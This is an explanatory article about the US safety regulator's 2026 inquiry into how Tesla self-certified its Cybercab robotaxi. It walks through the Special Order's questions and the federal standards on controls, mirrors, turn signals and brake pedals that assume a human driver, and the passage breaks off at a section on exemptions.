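# The US inquiry into how Tesla certified its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel

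## What is the Cybercab, and how does a car become legal to sell in the United States?

The Tesla Cybercab is a two-seat electric taxi that drives itself and has no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after certifying that it meets every applicable federal safety standard. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes and enforces those standards, opened an inquiry into the basis for the certification. Some of the standards describe equipment for a human driver, and the dispute is over how a car built without a place for a driver can meet them.

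### The car and its launch

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, unveiled the Cybercab in California in October 2024. He told the crowd that people would be able to buy one for under $30,000 and that it would arrive "before 2027", but added that he tended to be a little optimistic about dates (Fortune, 2024). Tesla met that date, announcing the first car off its Texas line on 17 February 2026 (Kothari, *Tesla Begins Cybercab Production. Now Comes The Hard Part*). Quartz (2026) dated volume production to April.

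Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes the car and how a trip works. A rider orders the car through an app. When it arrives, the nearest door detects the rider's phone and swings outward and upward. The car has two seats, a large touchscreen and no glove box. Once the rider has buckled up and the door has closed, a touch on the screen starts the trip. The rider cannot steer or work the brakes, but can have the car pull over by pressing "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or a stop button between the dome lights. In immediate danger, the rider can also pull the door lever fully, which releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane, or pull over if it is travelling fast.

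*Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026) describes brakes with a separate electric actuator at each wheel and no brake fluid, and steering that is also controlled electronically. A steering wheel or pedal added to the car would presumably just send electrical signals. Tesla staff can already move a stranded car with a virtual joystick on its touchscreen. The Cybercab relies on eight exterior cameras to monitor the road, while the rival services Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar, a laser-based sensor.

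The Cybercabs that carry the public have no steering wheel, but perhaps not every Cybercab that Tesla has built lacks one. Quartz reported in April that Tesla was also assembling a version that kept its steering wheel. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for fire and rescue crews, describes the car as "not typically equipped" with a wheel or pedals. When NHTSA opened the inquiry, it wrote in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that the cars lack "permanently attached" manual controls. Both wordings allow for controls that someone can fit and later remove, and NHTSA went on to ask Tesla about such controls.

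Accounts of the launch differ by a day. NHTSA says commercial service began on 3 September, when Tesla held an invitation-only event in Austin, and its date is the one that matters for the inquiry. Alvarez reports that rides opened to the general public at 5 p.m. the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, wrote on 4 September that Tesla had not said when it would start charging fares, although the rider guide from that day instructs customers to review an estimated fare before they confirm.

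The launch was small. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026) reported 45 Cybercabs among 420 Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas. Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026), citing the New York Times, also reported 45 Cybercabs but gave a lower total of 314 vehicles that Tesla could operate there without a driver. Customers could not choose a Cybercab when they ordered a ride, because the car they got depended on party size and which cars were free.

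The car that turned up was usually a Model Y, which Tesla also sells to the public. Tesla had run a robotaxi service with conventional cars in Austin since June 2025 and had extended it to five more cities in Texas and Florida (Condon, 2026, *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*). Safety drivers rode along at first, but by the Cybercab launch more than 200 of the cars were running without them. In its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, Tesla tells police and fire crews to expect nobody in the driver's seat of a Model Y in autonomous mode.

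The Cybercab was therefore not the first Tesla to carry paying passengers with no driver, but its hardware was new to the regulator. A Model Y has a steering wheel, a brake pedal and mirrors even when no one is using them, so it can meet a rule that requires a brake pedal, regardless of its software. Stanciuc noted the day after the launch that the agency was looking at the vehicle rather than the software.

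The fleet has grown quickly since. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports from Texas motor vehicle records that registered Cybercabs stood at 573 from late October and reached 773 on 17 November, passing the number of Tesla's registered Model Y robotaxis. The total was 1,107 by the end of the month, after Tesla registered 285 in a single day at Thanksgiving, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). The registration records do not show where a car will operate or whether it has carried anyone yet.

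Tesla has also begun taking private orders. In mid-November, *Tesla starts taking Cybercab orders for personal use* (Moon, 2026) reported that selected customers were receiving invitations to buy. On 3 December, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" that month, though the software for private owners was not finished. According to *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* (Levin), the car costs $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving software it needs to run. The article adds that no company has yet sold the public a self-driving vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals.

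### Self-certification

No public authority had approved the Cybercab's design when it picked up its first passenger, and US law did not require approval. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the "Safety Act", now Chapter 301 of Title 49 of the US Code), manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply with federal safety standards. Nearly every new car reaches the American market through this process, called self-certification, so it was not unusual for Tesla to use it.

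NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which new vehicles must meet, including No. 135 on car brakes, No. 111 on mirrors and rear visibility, and No. 108 on lights. The manufacturer then works out which standards, and which parts of them, apply to the vehicle it has designed. This is mostly routine for a conventional car, but it requires legal interpretation when a car has no driver to use the mirrors. NHTSA has said it will examine how far Tesla's certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

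Next, the manufacturer has to satisfy itself that the vehicle meets each standard on the list, which it can do in more than one way. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), a binding demand for sworn answers issued a week after the launch, required Tesla to specify whether it had used engineering analyses, physical tests, simulations or something else. Some standards also offer a choice of methods, and Tesla had to say which one it had picked.

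The manufacturer then attaches a certification label to the car and may sell it or put it on the road. NHTSA "does not pre-approve new vehicles or technologies", according to Axios. The Cybercab's label is on the door pillar on what Tesla's emergency guide calls the "driver's" side, and NHTSA asked for a photograph of it. Tesla did notify the agency that it had certified the Cybercab and planned to add vehicles and cities gradually.

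The government checks a car only after its manufacturer has certified it. NHTSA describes its role as oversight, which means investigating when certified vehicles appear not to meet the requirements. Condon (2026) explains in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that regulators look into only those certifications they believe might break the rules. An inquiry therefore means that the agency has doubts, but it has not found a violation. NHTSA estimated that this one covered 1,000 vehicles, at a time when 45 Cybercabs were registered in Texas. The gap makes sense because manufacturers certify cars when they make them, before the cars carry passengers.

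In Europe, as Stanciuc points out, a manufacturer needs type approval before a vehicle can carry passengers. An authority examines the design, and if the authority approves it, the manufacturer may sell cars built to that design. A disagreement about whether a mirror rule applies to a car without a driver would come up during that review, before the cars were on public roads. In the United States, such a disagreement can continue for months while the cars are in service and the factory is building more.

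That arrangement suits a manufacturer with an unusual design and confidence in its reading of the rules. It also leaves the manufacturer with the risk, because every car it builds in the meantime depends on that reading. Tesla could have asked NHTSA for an exemption, which permits a manufacturer to build a limited number of vehicles that do not meet named parts of the standards, but it did not. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) attributes this to scale, since Musk plans to build millions of Cybercabs and an exemption would limit production. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, has instead maintained that the company designed the car to meet all the federal standards from the start and so needs no exemption.

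### Two legal duties

NHTSA quoted two sections of the Safety Act at the head of its order to Tesla, and between them they give self-certification its force.

The first, 49 U.S.C. 30112, generally bars anyone from selling a new motor vehicle in the United States unless it both complies with all applicable standards and is covered by a certification. The ban also applies to making a vehicle for sale, offering it for sale, importing it, and introducing it into interstate commerce. This breadth matters for the Cybercab because in September Tesla owned all the Cybercabs in its taxi service and was not yet offering them to the public. NHTSA still cited the section. If the car turned out not to comply, the private sales that Musk has promised for December would fall directly under the ban on selling.

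The second duty, in 49 U.S.C. 30115, is not to issue a certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", the person issuing it has reason to know that it is false or misleading in a way that matters. The rule therefore depends on what a careful manufacturer would have known. A manufacturer might run sensible tests, find nothing wrong, and learn two years later that a batch of headlamps doesn't meet the standard. Its certificate was wrong, but issuing it didn't break this rule. A manufacturer that had a failed test in its files, or good grounds to think it had misread a standard, would much more likely have broken the rule.

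NHTSA can find out whether a Cybercab has an inside mirror by inspecting the car. But to judge whether Tesla took reasonable care in certifying it, the agency has to see how the company reached its conclusions. This is partly why the inquiry is about paperwork as much as cars. NHTSA says it aims to examine "the process and technical data" on which Tesla relied.

### Automated driving, and who regulates what

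Neither section mentions automation, which is usually described using a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person watches the road and remains the driver. The supervised self-driving software in Teslas that people drive themselves is Level 2. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4, the system drives within stated conditions and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to a safe state without help from anyone inside. Level 5 is the same as Level 4 but without the limits on conditions.

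At Level 3 and above, engineers call the hardware and software together an automated driving system (ADS), because it performs the whole driving task while engaged. Tesla describes the Cybercab as Level 4. An ADS's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designs it for, such as particular streets, speeds, weather or hours of the day. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe the Cybercab's domain for each place where it runs. The level is the maker's own engineering description of its design and gives no legal permission, so a Level 4 car must meet the federal standards like any other car.

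Those federal standards cover a vehicle's equipment and how that equipment performs. States regulate the vehicle's use on the road through registration, traffic law, insurance and, for cars without a driver, any permission they choose to require. The Safety Act partly separates these roles, because a state may enforce its own standard on an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers only if the two are identical. So when Texas registers another 200 Cybercabs, it is not deciding whether they comply with the federal brake standard. Even if NHTSA found no violation, Tesla would still have to meet a state's requirements to run the cars there.

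California shows how much the second half can involve. According to the law firm DK Law, the state requires companies with driverless vehicles to keep an emergency line that a human answers within 30 seconds, at any hour, and to give first responders a way to talk to a remote operator from the car. When officials order vehicles out of an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to comply. If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the police can issue a notice to its manufacturer. In April, California's motor vehicle department approved regulations that add 50,000 miles of staged testing for light vehicles. Tesla had not started that testing when DK Law wrote, though it was already producing Cybercabs in Texas.

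## What did the regulator ask Tesla in September 2026?

NHTSA opened an investigation on the day the Cybercab went into service, and a week later it ordered Tesla to answer 21 questions under oath. Most of them are about how Tesla decided the car was legal.

### The Audit Query of 3 September

The investigation, AQ26002, is an Audit Query, which NHTSA uses to check whether a manufacturer has met its legal obligations. An earlier Audit Query into Tesla, AQ25002, was about late crash reports. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes.

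In its one-page summary of the Cybercab inquiry, NHTSA gave "Public Information" as the prompt and cited no crash, injury or complaint. It relied on two undisputed facts, that Tesla certified the car and that the car has no permanent controls.

The Audit Query's stated purpose is to examine how Tesla arrived at its certification, not whether the Cybercab drives safely. A car could drive flawlessly and still not meet the standards, for example because it lacks a required mirror.

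The one subject NHTSA singled out in advance was the standards Tesla may have treated as inapplicable. A manufacturer that decides a standard does not apply has no reason to test the car against it, so that part of the certificate rests on a legal opinion. When NHTSA announced the inquiry on 4 September, it said that it was already rewriting its standards on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors, but that the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said it supported automated vehicles but had to "ensure that all of our laws are followed".

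The summary also contains the estimate of 1,000 vehicles, which was NHTSA's figure for the Cybercabs under investigation. NHTSA described only "a small number" as being in service. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026), for example, misreported the estimate as the number that Tesla was deploying in Austin, while Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) distinguished the two figures. The estimate was rough, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the actual total.

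### The Special Order of 10 September

NHTSA issued the 21 questions on 10 September in its Special Order, which became public on 15 September. Lambert (2026) reported that day, in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, that Peter Simshauser, the agency's chief counsel, had signed the order. He addressed it to Tesla's head of litigation and its associate general counsel for regulatory matters.

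The legal authority for the order is section 30166 of the Safety Act (U.S. Code, *Title 49—Transportation*), which allows the Secretary of Transportation to require any person, "by general or special order", to answer specific questions, under oath if the Secretary wishes. The Secretary has delegated this power to NHTSA's chief counsel. Under NHTSA's procedures in the Code of Federal Regulations (*General or special orders*, 2013), the chief counsel issues every order that requires a sworn answer and can demand documents in the same order. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, showed the same rule on sworn answers in February 2026.

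The ordinary letters that NHTSA sends manufacturers during an investigation are legally binding, as is the Special Order about the Cybercab. The agency's October 2025 letter to Tesla about late crash reports relied on the same section 30166, carried the same maximum daily penalty and the same cap, and also warned of court action. Lambert calls an Audit Query a request and a Special Order a legal demand, but this slightly oversimplifies the difference, because an Audit Query is the investigation itself and the letters sent during it are binding too.

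The main difference from NHTSA's 2025 letter is that the September 2026 request requires Tesla to answer under oath. A division chief in NHTSA's defects office signed the 2025 letter and sent it to Tesla's director of field quality, giving the company six weeks to answer. The letter also didn't require a senior company official to vouch for the answers, although Congress had told the Department of Transportation in 2015 to write rules requiring this even for ordinary requests.

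The Cybercab order requires an affidavit from "a responsible Tesla officer". The officer must state that he or she directed an inquiry reasonably designed to make the answers complete and correct, had Tesla's documents searched diligently, and produced what the search found. This makes it hard for the officer to later blame a junior engineer for overlooking a file.

If Tesla concluded that a mirror standard does not apply to a car without a driver, an officer could truthfully swear that this was its reasoning even if it is legally wrong. The affidavit should give NHTSA a reliable account of what Tesla did and why, but the agency would still have to decide whether Tesla was right.

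The oath is also weak evidence of how strongly NHTSA suspects Tesla, because the terms are standard. NHTSA (2021) sent the company an earlier Special Order over non-disclosure agreements that it feared might keep testers of the Full Self-Driving software from reporting safety problems. The wording on the affidavit, referral to the Department of Justice and criminal penalties was almost identical. Tesla received another Special Order in 2023, about its Autopilot driver-assistance system (Dnistran, 2023). Eric Williams, one of the two Tesla lawyers to whom NHTSA addressed the Cybercab order, had also received a copy of the 2021 order.

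NHTSA asked much more of Tesla in 2026 than in 2021. The 2021 order contained four requests, mostly for copies of agreements, and Tesla had 20 days to respond. In 2026 Tesla again had 20 days, until 30 September, but had to answer 21 requests, several of which call for an explanation of every standard on a long list. NHTSA later moved the deadline to 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla has since answered, but that the public version of its response contains no information.

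Under NHTSA's procedures as printed in 2013, a company must amend an answer if it later learns that the answer was wrong when given. It must also amend an answer that has since become untrue if failing to do so would amount to knowing concealment. In an enforcement investigation, this duty lasts until NHTSA closes the case.

### What the first ten requests cover

In request 1, NHTSA asks Tesla for the Cybercab's automation level, a photograph of its certification label and the total number of Cybercabs. Tesla must also list every place where the cars operate commercially or where it currently expects them to, and describe the limits that apply in each, such as maximum speed, road type or time of day. In request 2, NHTSA asks how Tesla plans to expand beyond those cars and places. The answers would help NHTSA estimate how many vehicles a mistaken certification would affect, now and later.

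Requests 3 and 4 require Tesla to list each standard that applies to the Cybercab and to which it certified the car, and to describe in detail how it decided which standards, or parts of standards, applied. The description matters because Tesla could have tested the car correctly against every standard on its list but left out others that apply.

The next three requests concern removable controls. In request 5, NHTSA asks Tesla to confirm whether a person can drive the car using temporarily attached controls. In request 6, it asks whether Tesla relied on such controls, or other equipment for a human driver, when certifying the car to any standard. If so, Tesla must describe them and name the standards.

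Tesla could answer yes to request 5 and no to request 6. For instance, it might plug in a steering wheel only to move cars around a factory yard, without relying on the wheel for certification. If Tesla did rely on such equipment, request 7 would be awkward to answer, because the company must explain how removing the equipment is consistent with the make-inoperative rule, the Safety Act's ban on knowingly disabling equipment installed to meet a safety standard.

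NHTSA does not allege that Tesla did any of this. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* points out that the order does not establish that Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. But the agency evidently considered this a serious possibility, because in many of the later requests it asks Tesla whether its answer would change if temporary controls were fitted.

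Requests 8 and 9 cover the evidence for and against the Cybercab's compliance. Tesla must explain separately, for each standard on its list, how it determined that the car complied, and a general statement that the car passed its tests would not be enough.

In request 9, NHTSA demands any information indicating that the car does *not* comply, including tests that Tesla considered "a non-test, a failure, or otherwise invalid". Engineers sometimes have good reasons to throw out a test, for example because a sensor came loose or somebody loaded the car incorrectly. Under this wording, Tesla has to hand over a bad braking result that it could otherwise have left out as invalid, and can argue about its validity afterwards. Such records are directly relevant to whether Tesla took reasonable care.

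Request 10, the longest of the ten, concerns the subject NHTSA had singled out a week earlier. Federal regulations state which standards apply to passenger cars. Tesla must list any of those standards, or any aspect of one, that it contends does not apply to the Cybercab, and describe "the entire basis" for each contention. Together, Tesla's answers to requests 3 and 10 should account for every passenger-car standard, either as one to which it certified the car, as one it considers inapplicable, or as partly both.

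NHTSA said Tesla might argue, among other things, that a standard was developed for vehicles with human drivers, without considering vehicles that perform the whole driving task themselves. Lambert thinks this is the core of Tesla's likely defence.

Under the last part of request 10, Tesla must state, for each standard it considers inapplicable, whether it based its certification on that claim or on "other facts or circumstances". For example, Tesla might believe that the rule on inside mirrors does not apply to the Cybercab, and might also have checked a car with a mirror temporarily fixed to the windshield. These justifications have different weaknesses, and NHTSA wants to know which one Tesla relied on when it certified the car, so that the company cannot choose the stronger one afterward.

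From request 11 onwards, NHTSA takes individual standards in turn, including those on dashboard controls, turn signals, mirrors and brakes.

NHTSA does not find in the order that the Cybercab violates a standard. Lambert's interpretation is that the agency is asking Tesla to defend a certification "it suspects can't be defended". NHTSA's questions do show doubt, and it comes close to stating a view in a later request about foot-operated brakes. But it would have less need to ask for Tesla's reasoning if it had already reached a conclusion.

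### The penalties for not answering

In the order, NHTSA warned that a failure to respond "fully or truthfully" could cost Tesla up to $27,874 for each day it lasted. The total for a related series of violations is capped at $139,356,994, the figure behind the phrase "$139M at stake" in the description of Lambert's article. If Tesla had ignored the original deadline and NHTSA had obtained one maximum penalty for every day after it, the total would have taken 5,000 days to reach the cap, until June 2040.

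The fine could in principle grow faster if each unanswered request counted as a separate violation. The maximum is $27,874 "per violation per day" under the regulation printed in the Federal Register (2024), so twenty-one unanswered requests would cost about $585,000 a day and reach the cap in roughly eight months. NHTSA warned only of a daily amount in its order and did not say that each request would count separately.

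Neither figure is specific to the Cybercab. Congress set the amounts at $21,000 a day and $105 million in total in 2015, and the government has since raised both for inflation. The cap was about $115 million in the 2021 order. These penalties apply only to Tesla's duty to answer, so Tesla could answer every question honestly and owe nothing under this provision, even if NHTSA concluded that the certification was wrong. The Safety Act has separate penalties for wrong certification.

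Besides seeking financial penalties, NHTSA can refer a failure to answer to the Department of Justice, which can ask a federal court to compel a response. If Tesla disobeyed the court's order, the court could punish it for contempt. Falsifying or withholding information can also be a crime, punishable by a fine, up to 15 years in prison, or both.

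## Which safety standards assume a human driver?

Starting with request 11 of the Special Order, NHTSA asks about five standards that assume a human driver: No. 101 on controls and displays, No. 102 on showing the selected gear, No. 108 on lights, No. 111 on rear visibility and No. 135 on brakes. That assumption causes Tesla far more trouble in some places than in others.

How much trouble a provision causes for a car without manual controls depends on what it regulates. An equipment rule requires a car to have a particular item, such as a mirror, so a car without the item breaks the rule unless the rule doesn't apply to that car. A conditional rule regulates an item only if the manufacturer fits it, so the manufacturer can comply by leaving it out. A performance rule sets a result, such as a maximum stopping distance, that the car must achieve whether a person or a computer is driving. Standard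 No. 135 contains all three kinds of rule.

| Standard | What it requires | Type of rule | What is publicly known of the Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 101 | Listed controls within the driver's reach, listed warning lights in the driver's sight | Conditional | Large touchscreen |
| No. 102 | Gear position displayed in view of the driver | Equipment | Large touchscreen |
| No. 108 | Turn signal that cancels when the steering wheel turns | Equipment | No permanent steering wheel |
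| No. 111 | Flat inside mirror and flat outside mirror on the driver's side | Equipment | No permanent mirrors |
| No. 111 | Image of the area behind the car | Equipment | Eight exterior cameras, large touchscreen |
| No. 135 | Foot control for the service brakes | Equipment | No permanent brake pedal |
| No. 135 | Brake warning light in clear view of the driver | Equipment | Large touchscreen |
| No. 135 | Stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres | Performance | Electric brake actuator at each wheel |

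### Controls, warning lights and the gear display

No. 101 is probably the easiest of the five for a car like the Cybercab to meet. It is meant to let drivers find the right control without taking their attention off the road for long. The version in force in August 2026, *Standard No. 101; Controls and displays* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers a car "fitted with" a control, warning light or gauge on the standard's two lists, so a car without cruise control needs no cruise control button. The standard also defines a control as hand-operated, which excludes pedals.

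In request 11, NHTSA asks whether and how the Cybercab meets three paragraphs of No. 101. A driver wearing a seat belt must be able to operate the listed controls (S5.1.1) and see the listed warning lights and gauges when they are on (S5.1.2). The labels must look upright to the driver (S5.2.6). Meeting these requirements doesn't seem physically difficult, since riders start a trip on the Cybercab's touchscreen after buckling up and so can evidently see and reach it. The harder question is whether a rider counts as "the driver" and, if not, what the requirements mean in a car without one.

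Tesla cannot avoid No. 101 just by leaving out every item on the standard's lists, because other standards require some of those items. No. 135, for example, requires a brake warning light and refers to No. 101 for the light's wording.

Standard No. 102 is meant to reduce shifting errors. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a car whose automatic transmission has a park position must display the gear positions and the one selected "in view of the driver" whenever the transmission is out of park or someone could shift it. A more recent text on FindLaw, *Standard No. 102; Transmission shift position sequence, starter interlock*, requires all of this information to appear in a single location.

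Under the same standard, a manual gearbox's shift pattern needs to be displayed only "when a driver is present in the driver's seating position". The paragraph on automatics contains no such condition, so on its face it applies even when the driver's seat is empty or the car has no driver's seat.

In Request 12, the agency asks whether and how the Cybercab displays its shift position. Riders never choose a gear, so the display would do little for them. Tesla could put it on the touchscreen at almost no cost, so a missing gear display would be much easier to fix than a missing pedal.

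### Turn signals

In most cars, the turn signal switches itself off when the driver straightens the steering wheel after a turn. Without this feature, drivers would more often leave a signal flashing and mislead the people around them. Paragraph S9.1.1 of No. 108 requires this feature and a manual control.

In request 13, NHTSA asks whether the Cybercab has a turn signal unit that cancels itself "by steering wheel rotation", and whether it has a manually operated control for the unit. If either answer is no, Tesla must explain in detail how it determined that the car complied with S9.1.1. The first answer is almost certainly no for a Cybercab carrying the public, because it has no steering wheel, but it might be different if Tesla fitted a temporary one.

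The software that steers the Cybercab can presumably also switch off the signal at the end of a turn, so other drivers would see what the rule is meant to show them. But S9.1.1 specifies the mechanism as well as the result, and a different mechanism doesn't match the wording even if it works equally well.

### Mirrors and the rearview image

No. 111 is meant to reduce deaths and injuries that occur when a driver lacks a clear view to the rear, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*. A passenger car needs an inside mirror, an outside mirror on the driver's side, and a rearview image, which in practice comes from a camera. Both mirrors must be "of unit magnification", meaning they are flat and show objects at the size the driver would see by looking directly from the same distance. The inside mirror must show the road from 61 metres behind the car to the horizon, according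 to a 2014 rule in the Federal Register.

The Cybercab's eight exterior cameras may well cover more of its surroundings than two mirrors would. They probably don't satisfy the mirror provisions, though, because NHTSA has interpreted those provisions as requiring more than an adequate view. Someone once asked the agency whether a convex mirror could serve as the driver's outside mirror on a passenger car if it gave the required field of view. NHTSA replied that even then, the "plain language" of the standard did not allow it.

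The rearview image is a separate requirement with a narrower purpose. NHTSA added it in 2014 to reduce deaths and injuries from back-over incidents, in which a reversing vehicle hits someone behind it, according to the agency's test procedure for the standard. The 2014 rule added to the mirror requirements without changing them, according to a footnote reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility*, so a car with a reversing camera still needs its mirrors.

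NHTSA devotes four requests to this standard. In request 14, it asks whether Tesla decided that any part of the passenger-car section does not apply to the Cybercab, and why. In requests 15 and 16, it asks whether the car has an inside mirror and any outside mirrors of unit magnification, and in request 17, whether it has a rearview image that meets the standard. If Tesla answers yes to any of the last three, it must describe the equipment and supply a drawing showing its location.

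NHTSA has noted that the Cybercab has no permanent mirrors, but it is less clear whether the car meets the rearview image requirement. A camera that feeds the driving software does not necessarily show an image to anyone in the car. Tesla could show one on the touchscreen, but it would again have to say who counts as the driver viewing it.

### Brakes

No. 135 is the hardest of the five for Tesla. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems* (1995) replaced an older standard, No. 105, with No. 135 for passenger cars. Its purpose is safe braking in normal and emergency driving. As of August 2026, S5.3.1 of eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* requires the service brakes, which slow the car in ordinary driving, to work "by means of a foot control".

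No. 135 requires a foot control in every car it covers. Some of its other requirements are conditional, which helps the Cybercab. For example, a warning label about brake fluid is compulsory only on a vehicle "equipped with hydraulic brakes", and the Cybercab reportedly uses no brake fluid. A ban on switches that disable the antilock system likewise covers only vehicles that have such a system.

No. 135 allows electric brakes like Tesla's and a control that sends its signal electrically, so a pedal that works as a sensor, with no mechanical link to the wheels, would be acceptable. But it would still have to be a foot control. The standard defines two dozen terms but not "foot control," which may leave Tesla some freedom over what the control looks like. That freedom seems unlikely to cover the Cybercab's "Pull Over" and stop buttons, because riders press them by hand, and pressing one makes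 the driving system pull over rather than letting the rider decide how hard to brake, as a pedal would.

The parking brake requirement is easier to meet. The control must be independent of the service brake control, but it can be operated by hand or foot, so a switch might qualify. The brake itself must use friction and hold mechanically once engaged.

In request 19, NHTSA quotes the foot-control sentence and asks Tesla to explain in detail how the Cybercab satisfies it. According to Carscoops, the agency also reminds Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with this provision without a foot-operated service brake. In the order, NHTSA also asks how the vehicles comply without a formal exemption. Rivers, writing after Tesla had replied, could only guess that the company might have a hidden control or "a creative answer".

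A brake pedal might even be a hazard in a robotaxi. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a passenger could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated system. That is a good reason to change the rule, and NHTSA has proposed doing so.

Separate tests measure how quickly the car stops. In the main one, the tester brings a fully loaded car to 100 km/h (62 mph), shifts to neutral and brakes as hard as the conditions allow. At least one of six stops must be no longer than 70 metres (230 feet). The car must stay within a lane 3.5 metres wide, and above 15 km/h no wheel may lock for more than a tenth of a second. The tester later repeats the stops with the car lightly loaded.

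For a car too slow to reach 100 km/h, the tester uses a lower speed and a formula for the limit:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

Here S is the stopping distance in metres and V is the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the formula gives the same 70 metres, with 10 from the first term and 60 from the second. The first term is the distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds at constant speed, which in effect allows for the time the brakes need to take hold. The second corresponds to steady braking at about 6.4 metres per second squared, roughly two-thirds of the acceleration due to gravity. Neither term includes time for a driver to notice a hazard, because the measurement starts when force reaches the brake control. The limit therefore tests the brakes and tyres, and makes just as much sense for a car driven by software.

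A car with electrically actuated brakes must also make ten stops with the battery that powers them run down to a specified low level. It makes each stop from 100 km/h, or from its top speed if that is lower, and at least two must be within 70 metres. The test guards against the brakes weakening when the battery is nearly empty, which is as much a danger in a Cybercab as in any other electric car.

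The Cybercab might pass all these tests comfortably, but even the performance rules in eCFR describe the test in terms of a pedal. The tester must press it with a force between 65 and 500 newtons (about 15 to 112 pounds), and the car must meet every service brake requirement "solely by use of the service brake control". Without a pedal, the tester has no force to measure and no defined moment from which to measure the stopping distance. In one test, for cars without antilock brakes, NHTSA allows "a mechanical brake pedal actuator" to replace the driver's foot, but the car still needs a pedal.

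Tesla could have dealt with this by attaching a temporary pedal for the tests, or by sending the brakes an electronic command and measuring from that moment. The two methods might test the brakes equally well, but they would have different legal consequences, which helps explain why NHTSA asks about temporary controls so often. Neither would put a foot control in the cars that carry passengers.

No. 135 also requires a brake warning light "in front of and in clear view of the driver". The light must come on if the power source for electric brakes fails, or if a control circuit fails in a car that sends the brake signal electrically. A passenger who saw the warning in a Cybercab could press a stop button but could not take over the driving. For worn brake linings, the manufacturer can either warn the driver or make the wear visible from outside or underneath the car. The second option doesn't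 require a driver, because a mechanic at a Tesla depot could check the linings.

### The steering wheel and the accelerator

The safety standards treat the Cybercab's missing parts quite differently from one another, though news reports tend to list them together. Fortune (2026), for instance, described steering wheels, mirrors and brake pedals as "typically required in vehicles".

No federal safety standard requires an accelerator pedal, which NHTSA has confirmed, according to the trucking magazine Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. Federal rules do require a brake pedal.

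NHTSA's reported confirmation did not cover the steering wheel, so it is less certain whether the standards require one. They mention steering wheels but do not seem to directly require manufacturers to fit them. Under the eCFR's text of No. 101, a horn control in the centre of the steering wheel needs no label, and labels on the wheel may tilt when the driver turns it. These provisions set rules for a steering wheel if the vehicle has one. No. 135 lets the tester make steering corrections during a stop but does not specify the equipment for making them.

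The turn signal provision in No. 108 comes closest to requiring a steering wheel, because it requires the signal to cancel when the wheel rotates. But the provision regulates the signal, so it would be an odd place to require a wheel. The missing steering wheel, though more conspicuous, may therefore matter less in law than the missing brake pedal.

### The 2022 rule on protecting occupants

NHTSA has already updated one group of standards, those for occupant protection, to accommodate vehicles without steering wheels. It finalised the rule in 2022, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. These standards govern how well a car protects the people inside it in a crash, with seat belts and air bags for example. They needed revision because a driver's air bag normally sits in the steering wheel, and a tester who has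 to put a crash dummy in the driver's seat must first know which seat that is.

The rule is also modest evidence that a steering wheel is not required, because NHTSA would have had less reason to write crash requirements for cars without one if another standard had banned them. The evidence is not conclusive, since a manufacturer could also have put such cars on the road under an exemption.

The 2022 rule left the driver in the standards meant to prevent crashes. NHTSA numbers those in the 100s and the crash-protection standards in the 200s, and all five standards discussed here are in the 100s. Tesla can use the updated requirements to certify the Cybercab's protection in a crash, but they don't provide an alternative to a mirror or a brake pedal. As Tesla prepared to launch the Cybercab, NHTSA had proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake controls in cars designed never to have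 a human driver, but the foot-control sentence was still in force on 10 August 2026, less than a month before the first paid rides.

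## When does a car without driver controls need an exemption?

A new car needs an exemption if it fails to meet a federal safety standard that applies to it. No law requires an exemption merely because the car has no steering wheel. Section 30112 of the U.S. Code, which generally bans selling or deploying non-compliant vehicles, does not mention steering wheels or pedals. The exceptions it allows that matter most for robotaxis are general exemptions under section 30113, which allow commercial use, and special exemptions under section 30114, for purposes such as research.

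### Why people say that robotaxis need one

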